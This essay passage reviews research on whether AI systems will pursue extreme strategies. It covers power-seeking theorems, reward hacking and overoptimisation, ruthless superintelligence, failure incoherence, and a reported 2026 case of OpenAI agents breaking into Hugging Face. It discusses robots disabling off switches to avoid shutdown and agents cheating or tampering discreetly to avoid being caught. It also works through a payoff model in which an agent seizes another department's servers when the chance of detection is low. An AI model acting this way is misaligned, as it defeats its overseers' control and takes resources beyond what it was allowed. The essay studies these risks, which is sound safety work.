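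The second row doesn't apply to a coffee robot that is already certain to succeed. A guaranteed outcome lies on the edge of the set of possible lotteries, not strictly inside it, because no probability can exceed 1. More power is therefore guaranteed to help only when success is uncertain.

Tarsney then proves that no ranking of all options by power can predict what random agents will choose. In an example with four possible outcomes, option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and hates the fourth prefers A, because A guarantees an outcome it likes and B gives it one with a probability of only five in six. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers B, which gives it that outcome with a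 probability of a half instead of a third. So to predict the choice we have to know something about the agent's goals.

Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, as Tarsney acknowledges, so the relations in the table will rarely hold exactly. The result matters more if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Almost every goal would then favour taking that chance, unless the agent's other prospects were already very good or the drawbacks were very large. The result predicts much less in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

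He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each of them has complete control over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### From most goals to the systems people build

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that the usual argument moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what it would do. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a good objection to the informal argument, but it doesn't refute the theorems, since a reward function is supposed to include everything the agent values, including any aversion to robbery. We then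 need to know how common such an aversion is among the systems people build, which the theorems don't show.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that these arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it only means raising the probability of success, then pouring one more bucket always promotes the goal of a full cauldron, but we still don't know whether a sensible agent would bother.

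Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe has to establish. This objection matters less for the coffee robot, because disabling an off switch is already an extreme strategy.

His objection to the counting itself is more damaging. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where each state stands for something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. We can make the same change for the robot at the two doors by replacing shutdown with a sleep mode that offers a choice of nine harmless programs. There are now twelve end states, and nine goals in twelve favour sleep, whereas three in four previously favoured avoiding shutdown. Yet a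 sleeping robot is no more useful than one that is off.

A defender could reply that the nine programs should count as one option, because the differences between them would not matter to a robot built to do things in the world. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it abandons the method of counting. That seems right, because assuming that a goal treats nine states alike requires knowledge of the goal, and similar knowledge might show that the robot's goal is to deliver coffee and that it has no reason to stay on afterwards.

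Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent was to have the rearranged values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more criminal goals, but he was never very likely to have any of them.

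Thorstad's comparison works only if the machine's education resembles his own in the relevant ways. He expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. As some support, he describes asking GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But its answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do while working on a task where an extreme strategy would help.

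J. Dmitri Gallow's results in *Instrumental Divergence* are more mixed. Gallow finds that even with randomly selected desires, instrumental rationality favours some kinds of choice, including choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve the agent's desires. The first fits the coffee robot, since its off switch is a source of chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open but doubts that disempowering people would keep them open, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the finding about preserving desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its present goals.

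Several of the people who proved the theorems agree that real goals won't be random. Turner and colleagues write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage dangerous power-seeking. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of future systems will be close to random draws. Training might make goals that favour keeping options open rarer than a count suggests, or it might make them more common, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues.

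I think the theorems are most useful as a warning about behaviour that training leaves undecided. If nobody has taught a robot how to treat its off switch, we shouldn't assume that its goal will favour being switched off. But even if three goals in four favour staying on, that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the robot will resist.

### Why coherent agents needn't care about the whole world

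Another argument for extreme strategies, the coherence argument, is based on whether an agent's preferences are consistent rather than on counting goals. Suppose a robot prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each trade up. A merchant could repeatedly trade it the three drinks in turn and collect a cent each time. According to the argument, training and competition will remove such exploitable patterns from capable systems. An agent without them behaves, under some further assumptions, as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. The argument's conclusion is that advanced systems will try to push the whole world towards whatever their utility function ranks highest.

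Philosophers dispute the earlier steps too, and Tarsney doubts that optimisation must produce maximisers of expected utility, though he assumes them in his own model. But even if those steps hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a utility function can be about anything, including the agent's own movements. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, gives the example of a robot that only twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to twitching whenever the robot can act, and 0 to doing anything else, the robot maximises utility. No merchant can exploit it, since it never trades. We can construct a function like this for any behaviour, so knowing that a system maximises some utility function doesn't tell us what it will do.

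A system can pursue a result with great skill without having goals beyond its task. This is one answer to the objection that nobody would pay for a twitching robot and that useful systems have to get results. The best chess programs play far better than any human and are very hard to exploit at chess, but they consider only legal moves. They don't break into an opponent's computer or try to distract a human player, although either might win them more games.

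The chess program is easy to keep within limits because it can choose only legal moves. A coffee robot with arms can reach the off switch, and an agent with access to a computer can do far more than its task requires. To limit such a system, its designers would have to restrict its actions or train it to have preferences about how it acts. Such preferences can be coherent. A robot that gives a utility of 0 to every history in which it touches the switch, and otherwise cares only about coffee, can be just as consistent as one that disables the switch.

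The counts also depend on whether goals can include preferences about actions. Turner and colleagues count reward functions over states. Suppose instead that every possible history of actions has its own reward, drawn independently, in a world without chance where the robot has the same number of actions to choose from at every step unless it shuts down. Every first move except shutting down is then followed by the same number of histories, so gathering resources is no more likely to be the best first move than twitching is. Shutting down is still a poor choice for most of these goals because it leaves the robot with only one possible history.

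## How training produces extreme strategies, and when it does not

A real robot's policy depends on how people train it, so neither the payoff condition nor a count of possible goals is enough to predict that policy. A system will learn an extreme strategy only if the strategy turns up in training and earns more reward than ordinary behaviour, and even then the system may learn something else from it.

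### What the system tries

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior a system has tried. Suppose an untrained coffee robot picks each move at random from ten options, and disabling its off switch takes six correct moves in a row. It will disable the switch about once in a million attempts, so the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 attempts is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, training has no example to reinforce, however much reward the strategy would have earned.

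One success at disabling the switch would have little effect on training either. In the coffee model, disabling the switch raises the success rate only from 90.4% to 99%. A delivered cup earns the same reward whether or not the robot disabled the switch, and it takes around fifty trials of each plan to distinguish the difference in success rates from luck. If nobody switches the robot off during training, there is no difference. But engineers could accidentally create an incentive to disable the switch if their interruptions during training regularly stop the robot from delivering the coffee.

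Rare strategies also spread slowly. In policy-gradient learning, a common form of RL, the system adjusts its probabilities after each attempt according to the reward it received. In the simplest case, with two options and a fixed step size, the time the better option takes to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. Meanwhile, the robot's walking earns reward in nine attempts out of ten, which makes the robot less likely to experiment.

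Theorems guarantee that some RL methods find the optimal policy, but they assume the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Alex Turner points out that a real robot that explored this way would soon destroy itself. So the theorems give little reason to expect real-world training to find the highest-scoring strategy.

Language models start RL with knowledge that the random robot lacks. In an earlier stage called pretraining, developers train them to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. A model trained on descriptions of switches, passwords and burglaries can use that knowledge to find the six moves instead of relying on luck alone. If it has a 50% chance of making each correct move, it will complete the whole sequence once in 64 attempts on average, or about 156 times in 10,000.

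*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives guessed numbers for a similar effect. Byrnes supposes that a model with random settings would produce a correct answer to a difficult mathematical proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. That probability might rise to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. RL would never get started on the random model, but after pretraining a correct proof would turn up about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to reinforce.

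Pretraining makes a model more likely to try unacceptable strategies too, since people write about fraud, heists and cheating in exams. But it also leads the model to act mostly as people would, and people mostly do the job they were given. Whether a model tries an extreme strategy depends on both effects.

A system may also arrive at a strategy it never tried. A robot that has been rewarded a thousand times for pushing boxes out of its way might also push away a hand reaching for its off switch. The 1% figure is therefore a fair estimate only for a system that learns about each strategy separately. Modern systems apply what they learn about one strategy to others, which is largely why they are useful.

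### Pressure on an imperfect measure

A strategy that turns up in training persists only if it scores well, and scoring rules often reward behaviour nobody intended. A graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the highest-scoring candidates, to breed a player for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The resulting player made moves so far away that the opponent's program crashed, and it won by default. This trick was probably easy to find by chance, because a faraway move differs from an ordinary one only in having larger coordinates.

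Skalse, Howe and colleagues analyze such cases formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A designer has a true reward in mind and gives the system a proxy for it. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. They show that a proxy made by leaving some terms out of the true reward, as an instruction about coffee leaves out everything else in the office, is usually hackable.

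The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Companies that train chatbots often ask people to compare pairs of responses, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then optimise the chatbot against these predictions, which are only a proxy for what people like. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". They used its judgements to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

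The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The pressure can be measured by how far selection moves the chatbot from its original policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes the responses it gives. For best-of-n it is

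KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

in units called nats. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score changes by

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Real quality first improves at a rate of about α, and the second term grows until it cancels the improvement. The formula implies a peak at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it selection does more harm than good.

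With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this.

| Responses to choose from | KL in nats | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result here than choosing from ten, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and his colleagues devised the formula using at most 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results when they later tested it with 60,000.

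For reinforcement learning (RL), the best fit was d(α − β log d), with different values of α and β. This curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. RL moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement or the same harm, so we can infer little about one method from a KL figure for the other. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, although this result may depend on the training settings.

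A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at almost the same KL. So these experiments don't support the idea that a more capable system exploits a given proxy faster. They compared only two sizes, though, both from the GPT-3 series, which is now very old.

Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. On average, quality then rises half as much as the proxy score and never declines. Since the gold scores did decline, the errors must have had some other pattern, such as overrating responses that were unusual in the training data.

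Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model it can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, extra optimisation has nothing left to work with. Doubling the data supports only about 0.7 nats more.

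The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M did almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4.

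Aouad and colleagues also review findings from after 2022. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Using several reward models together, or scoring uncertain responses pessimistically, reduces the damage. In a model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, an agent that optimises for consequences over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically badly with high probability.

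None of these chatbots disabled anything, and a badly chosen answer is much less serious than an extreme strategy. Best-of-n also applies weak selection pressure. The winning response has to be among the n that the chatbot wrote, so selection can multiply the probability of any response by at most n. Even with n at 60,000, a strategy with odds of one in a million would be chosen less than 6% of the time. RL has no such limit, because each round of training starts from the policy that the previous round produced.

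### What the trained system seeks

Even if training rewards an extreme strategy often enough to matter, it is unclear what the system learns from this. Textbooks commonly say that it learns to maximise reward. Turner disputed this in 2022, in an argument that became well known by the slogan "reward is not the optimization target".

The coffee robot illustrates Turner's point. Suppose people press a button to reward the robot whenever it brings a cup. The computations that led to the delivery concerned corridors, doors and cups, and the reward makes those computations more likely to recur. The robot has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. If it later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, and if it has come to care about coffee, constantly pressing the button would interfere with delivering coffee.

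Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied high reward, such as a cup arriving on a desk. Selection for reward therefore doesn't show that a trained system will aim for reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim in life.

Turner limited the argument to methods like policy gradients, in which reward adjusts the system but plays no part when it picks an action. Other RL systems predict the reward of each possible action and choose the one with the highest prediction. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern for the opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner and gwern could both be right, about different algorithms.

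Turner has since changed part of his case. He had assumed that a system would learn other values before it knew what reward was. But language models know about reward from pretraining, so RL could reinforce thoughts about it from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the normal result of RL. To support the latter point, he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model towards tampering step by step. The model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

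The term "reward hacking" adds to the confusion. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that often occur together. In the first, RL reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In the second, a model cheats on a task it was given. Neither requires a system that cares about reward for its own sake, and the tic-tac-toe player did not care about reward in that way.

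Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that a trained system will do whatever scores highest. But the coffee robot has just as much reason to disable its switch if it has learned to care about coffee as it does if it cares about reward.

### Byrnes's argument from impressive feats

We can also start from what people hope future systems will do and ask what kind of system could do it. Byrnes (2026) takes this approach in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, arguing that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be ruthless unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough first. He uses "ruthless" to mean ready to lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits the ASI, with no concern for whether people live or die. His argument goes roughly as follows.

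1. Some future AI systems will perform feats such as founding and running innovative companies for years, or inventing new sciences, without help.
2. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the system finds the right ones.
3. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the system searches for actions that bring about outcomes it prefers, or it imitates people who know what to do.
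4. Search for outcomes is ruthless by default, because the algorithm looks for whatever raises its objective, by any available means.
5. Imitation is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates mostly aren't. But it can't take a system far beyond what people have already worked out.
6. Superintelligence therefore has to rely on search for outcomes, whether it comes from a new kind of AI or from heavily modified language models.

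Byrnes is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that learns by reinforcement learning and plans with a model of the world, as he believes the brain does. His argument does not imply that current language models are ruthless, and he doesn't think they are.

Step 4 is closest to the coffee robot. Byrnes says that such algorithms turn "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which might mean drugging the human by force. He says they also turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In the payoff condition, if the penalty for tampering applies only when people notice, a system can avoid it by tampering more discreetly. Such training may teach the system to lower its chance of getting caught without changing its reasons for tampering.

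But "by default" covers two claims here. The first is that an objective that gives no weight to people will produce plans that give no weight to people, which is true almost by definition. The second, which is Byrnes's main claim, is that nobody knows how to write an adequate penalty for a system that can think of routes its designers didn't foresee. He supports it with the experience of people who worked on RL and planning before language models became dominant, many of whom saw their systems exploit loopholes. Collections of such cases show that systems exploit loopholes easily, but not how often, because nobody collects the runs in which a system did what its designers wanted.

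Humans are a counterexample, since they plan for outcomes and are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and that programmers would have to build something equivalent into machines. He hopes they will, but thinks nobody has yet worked out how. So his conclusion applies only if research on this problem fails.

### Must search take over?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a different objection in January 2026, shortly before Byrnes's essay appeared. He accepts that a system seeking power is a real risk, but he thinks the pessimists treat a vague argument about incentives as a proof, and that the argument assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He thinks Anthropic's research suggests that models are psychologically much more complicated than that. A coding model might understand that extra computers would help it finish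 a program and still only write the program, because that is what training shaped it to do.

Byrnes responds to objections of this kind that a system whose goal is a mixture of paper clips, staples and other office supplies is no safer for people than one whose goal is only paper clips. Variety helps only if the mixture includes real concern for people.

That is right, but it leaves out where a language model's mixture of goals comes from. A random collection of goals would probably contain nothing that penalises disabling an off switch, but one learned from human writing and then from training for good character probably does contain something like that. Even a weak aversion can be enough when the system would gain little from tampering. Amodei's objection is therefore stronger for systems built on imitation than for those Byrnes mainly has in mind.

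Much then depends on step 5 of Byrnes's argument, the claim that imitation can't go far beyond human data. In the comments under the essay, Byrnes defends it with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences, as humanity did after 30,000 BC, but Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not.

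His reason is that a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it hasn't learned to imitate how Joe changed during that month in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has invented yet. He also thinks notes don't solve the problem. If a succession of clever adults who had never heard of linear algebra each worked on it for an hour and then passed on their notes, they would not invent it, because becoming familiar enough with the ideas to build on them takes longer than an hour.

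So the models in the box would have to keep changing their own parameters, and they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. Byrnes concludes that they would have to choose ideas by their results, and that after enough centuries almost everything in the models would come from that selection rather than from human text.

One commenter agreed that parameters would need to change but disputed what would follow. Developers could continue character training throughout, so that its share never shrinks to nothing. The models could also check new ideas against the values they already have, as people do when they interpret an experience. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that a decent character would survive a great deal of learning from results this way. Byrnes asked what the new training data would consist of and where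 it would come from. He complained that people who work on language models tend to assume somebody will solve continual learning and don't think about how.

Nobody has run an experiment like the box, so neither side has experimental evidence. Byrnes has a good argument that learning from results must play a large part, but it doesn't show that this learning must erode everything else. That depends on whether ruthless behaviour ever gets better results, and on how strongly the developers push back when it does. The commenter's proposal relies on a model judging its own character accurately after that character may have started to change.

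### How far today's models depend on RL

If imitation keeps current models from being ruthless, it matters how much of their ability still comes from imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* puts the share at 99%. Byrnes thinks that when a model takes a skilful step, it is nearly always because people would write something similar in similar circumstances.

He meant his guessed numbers for the mathematical proof to illustrate this. The chance of a correct answer rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 30%, or about 49.5 powers of ten. Pretraining accounts for 47 of them, or 95%, which is a little less than the share he states, though he calls the example somewhat made up. He also believes that RL changes a model's parameters much less than pretraining does, partly because most of the computing power in RL goes into generating attempts.

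Even if RL only selects among habits the model learned in pretraining, it could still make a rare form of cheating common. The later stages of training raise the success rate from one in a thousand to nearly one in three. An increase of that size would also take a form of cheating from one in a thousand attempts to almost a third of them.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay also objected that developers are using more and more RL, so papers showing its limited role may soon be out of date. Byrnes largely accepts this. In *Foom & Doom 2* he says his rule of thumb may stop being true if RL on checkable problems grows enough, and that people should then worry more about deception.

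Byrnes explains this by dividing a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn to betrayal given an opportunity, and everything else, such as rambling and bad temper. Training on human feedback removes most of the rambling and bad temper, but it can't separate the first two kinds because they look the same to the people giving feedback. RL on checkable problems then selects for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour treachery. Some early training problems had bugs that let a model succeed by cheating, and he says developers will presumably fix them. He doesn't know whether better training problems could remove the effect completely.

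### Systematic or erratic errors

Byrnes expects capable systems to pursue the wrong thing consistently, but they may instead fail mostly in ways that serve no purpose. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow and tasks get harder.

They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The total error is bias squared plus variance, and they define error-incoherence as the share of the total that comes from variance. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, its mistakes follow no pattern.

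Suppose a coffee robot is supposed to put the cup on a mark.

| Robot | Average miss | Typical spread | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 cm | 4 cm | 9 + 16 = 25 | 64% |
| New model | 1 cm | 2 cm | 1 + 4 = 5 | 80% |

The new robot is better in both respects, but a larger share of its remaining error is erratic. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean a model has become less reliable overall.

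Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions designed to reveal dangerous tendencies. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions need longer reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic.

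The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and slightly more erratic errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there reliably.

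Averaging answers reduces the erratic part of the error. The researchers took 320 samples per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the old coffee robot, averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance from 16 to 0.5, and 95% of the remaining error would be systematic. People can't average over actions such as deleting a file, but a system that checks and corrects its own work might achieve something similar. More capable systems could then become more consistent, including in the mistakes they make.

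Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason they suggest is that almost none of the possible systems that change over time optimise a fixed objective. Like the theorems about power, this argument rests on counting possibilities, and it leaves out how hard developers are working to produce systems that reach objectives.

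The study is also weaker evidence about extreme strategies than its conclusion suggests. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched those tasks fairly well. When an objective is badly specified, as in the coffee example, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve.

Their measure would also classify a rare extreme strategy as erratic. Suppose a robot disables its switch in one run out of a hundred and behaves perfectly in the rest. If we score disabling the switch as 1 and leaving it alone as 0, the average error is 0.01, so the bias squared is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. Error-incoherence is then 99%, even if the robot carefully plans the tampering each time.

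## Why extreme moves may not pay, and whether that will last

People who expect narrow tasks to stay narrow can accept the payoff condition but dispute its numbers. They think an extreme move usually adds little to the chance of finishing a modest job, takes a lot of work, often fails, and brings serious consequences if someone notices. Zador argued this briefly in the 2019 thread. Later writers have added reasons why developers and customers would keep extreme moves unattractive.

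### When the ordinary way is cheaper

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, reviewed the theoretical and experimental evidence for power-seeking and found neither strong. He accepts that a robot can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed, but he doesn't think every plan for fetching coffee must therefore include protecting the robot. He argues that only extreme optimisation pressure would push a harmless errand that far, and that the standard examples assume such pressure. Bostrom's machine keeps re-checking its 32 paperclips, and Arbital's builds a fortress around a button it has to keep pressed and then uses up another star. Both do this for a tiny gain in certainty, as does the broomstick that keeps pouring water in the Sorcerer's Apprentice example.

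Crawford objects on commercial grounds that nobody needs the extra certainty and that the fortress would be a terrible investment. People have an economic reason to build systems that account for return on investment. Even a real paperclip factory would be run for profit, so its owners wouldn't want to flood the market.

The argument that extreme moves bring a poor return seems right about fortresses and stars. It is less reassuring about disabling off switches, because it rules out only moves that use a lot of the agent's own resources. If an agent breaks into somebody else's computers to finish its job, somebody else pays for the electricity. Human firms understand return on investment very well, and some of them still dump waste in rivers. A system that weighs returns will avoid extreme moves that use a lot of its own resources and keep the others, unless its objective also counts harm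 to other people.

A system may also end up pursuing something its company doesn't want, because nobody can yet shape a system's goals precisely. For example, a company with no use for raising reliability from 99.999% to 99.9999% may still train a system that pursues the increase. Companies also profit from systems that pursue outcomes and find unexpected ways to achieve them, even though nobody profits from a system that seizes power.

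One of the experiments Crawford reviews can be used to support both sides. In work OpenAI published in 2020, pairs of simulated agents played hide-and-seek tens of millions of times among walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade a room with boxes. The seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. In the most advanced strategy, the hiders locked every object at the start. Carlsmith took this as evidence that AI systems discover that acquiring resources is useful. Crawford points out that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them, so they weren't taking things for no reason. But they did take them once it helped them hide. He adds that a more intelligent agent might have thought further ahead, so he doesn't treat the result as strong evidence against power-seeking either.

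Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that stronger optimisation can make a narrow system narrower, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. If a task is limited in space, time and scope, and the objective penalises resource use and side effects, optimising harder removes whatever the task doesn't need, including the capacity to plan anything else. He writes that components built this way would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination". However intelligent a translation system is, its only goal is to translate the current sentence, so any effort to protect itself for the future would be wasted.

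This works well against plans unrelated to the task. But disabling the off switch helps the coffee robot deliver coffee, so harder optimisation alone would not remove that step from its plan. Drexler's full set of conditions would rule it out, because his objective penalises unintended effects on people. Safety then depends on someone specifying that penalty correctly.

Drexler also expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. Developers now sell general language models that translate, write code and make plans, so a customer who wants only translation also gets the other skills. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler acknowledges that these models are far from anything he anticipated, though he thinks his abstract picture of AI development still fits "quite well". That picture does fit the many customers who give a model one bounded job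 at a time, but their safety no longer comes from the model's lack of other abilities.

### Getting noticed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what happens to systems that misbehave. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They also argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably in less critical jobs, where a system that takes commands too literally would fail. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a system's internals, using AI to help detect deception, and adding safeguards outside the system.

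A threat of shutdown deters only a system that foresees it and has something to lose. A coffee robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup loses nothing if its owners scrap it afterward. Discarding systems that steal works even if they have no foresight, but only if someone detects the theft.

Noticing the harm an AI agent causes may not be enough to stop it. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that to shut off a rogue agent, people have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible, and have some way of forcing that hardware to shut down. If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, all three would succeed only about 73% of the time.

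In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't at first know who was behind the attack, and that OpenAI later revealed its agents were responsible. Attribution therefore depended partly on the developer coming forward. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises about a loss of control at an AI lab and found that monitoring and response were well behind what models could do.

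In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident. But they think control will keep up with improving agents only if companies invest in new methods, turn existing research into usable tools, and change how they work so that staff adopt those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They are cautiously optimistic that all this can succeed. On their account, an agent's risk of being detected could fall if people stop investing in control.

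### A case where the choice reverses

Suppose an agent has to finish a data analysis by a deadline. With the computers its owners provide, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it also takes over another department's servers and nobody notices, it succeeds 98% of the time. Taking them over costs it effort worth a hundredth of a finished analysis. If somebody notices, the analysis fails and the owners withdraw the agent from service, which loses it four future analyses that it also values. With d as the chance of somebody noticing, taking the servers is worth

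0.98(1 − d) − 4d − 0.01.

This is more than the ordinary 0.90 when d is below about 1.4%.

| Chance of somebody noticing | Value of taking the servers | Value of the ordinary way | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.472 | 0.900 | Ordinary way |
| 5% | 0.721 | 0.900 | Ordinary way |
| 2% | 0.870 | 0.900 | Ordinary way |
| 1% | 0.920 | 0.900 | Take the servers |
| 0.1% | 0.965 | 0.900 | Take the servers |

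The agent behaves perfectly at 2% and takes the servers at 1%, with the same goal in both cases, so its owners could have seen years of good behaviour at 2% without any warning.

Greater capability can make an extreme move less worthwhile, at least while the job stays the same. People who worry about extreme strategies often say that they become less risky as systems become more capable, and in this example an agent that is better at hiding does face a lower d. But a more capable agent is also better at ordinary work. If it could finish 96% of its analyses with its own computers, the servers would add so little that taking them would be worthwhile only if d were below 0.2%. At 97%, taking them would never be worthwhile.

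The job probably won't stay the same. Owners tend to give a better agent harder work, which could push its ordinary success rate back down to 90%. They may also give it longer jobs. If one job is worth ten of the old analyses and everything else stays as before, the agent gains by taking the servers whenever d is below about 5.7%. Owners could offset this with heavier consequences. For the original job, an agent that stood to lose twenty future analyses instead of four would take the servers only if d were below about 0.33%. But this works only if the agent cares about its future work.

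### What trial and error removes

Developers build AI systems largely by trial and error, and this process might never reach an extreme strategy even if that strategy would score highest. A system can gain a little by cheating in ways nobody notices, but if it does open and serious harm, people delete it. Even larger harm would benefit the system only if it defeated everyone who could delete it. To reach an extreme strategy, a process that improves systems step by step would therefore have to pass through a long stretch in which bolder systems do worse.

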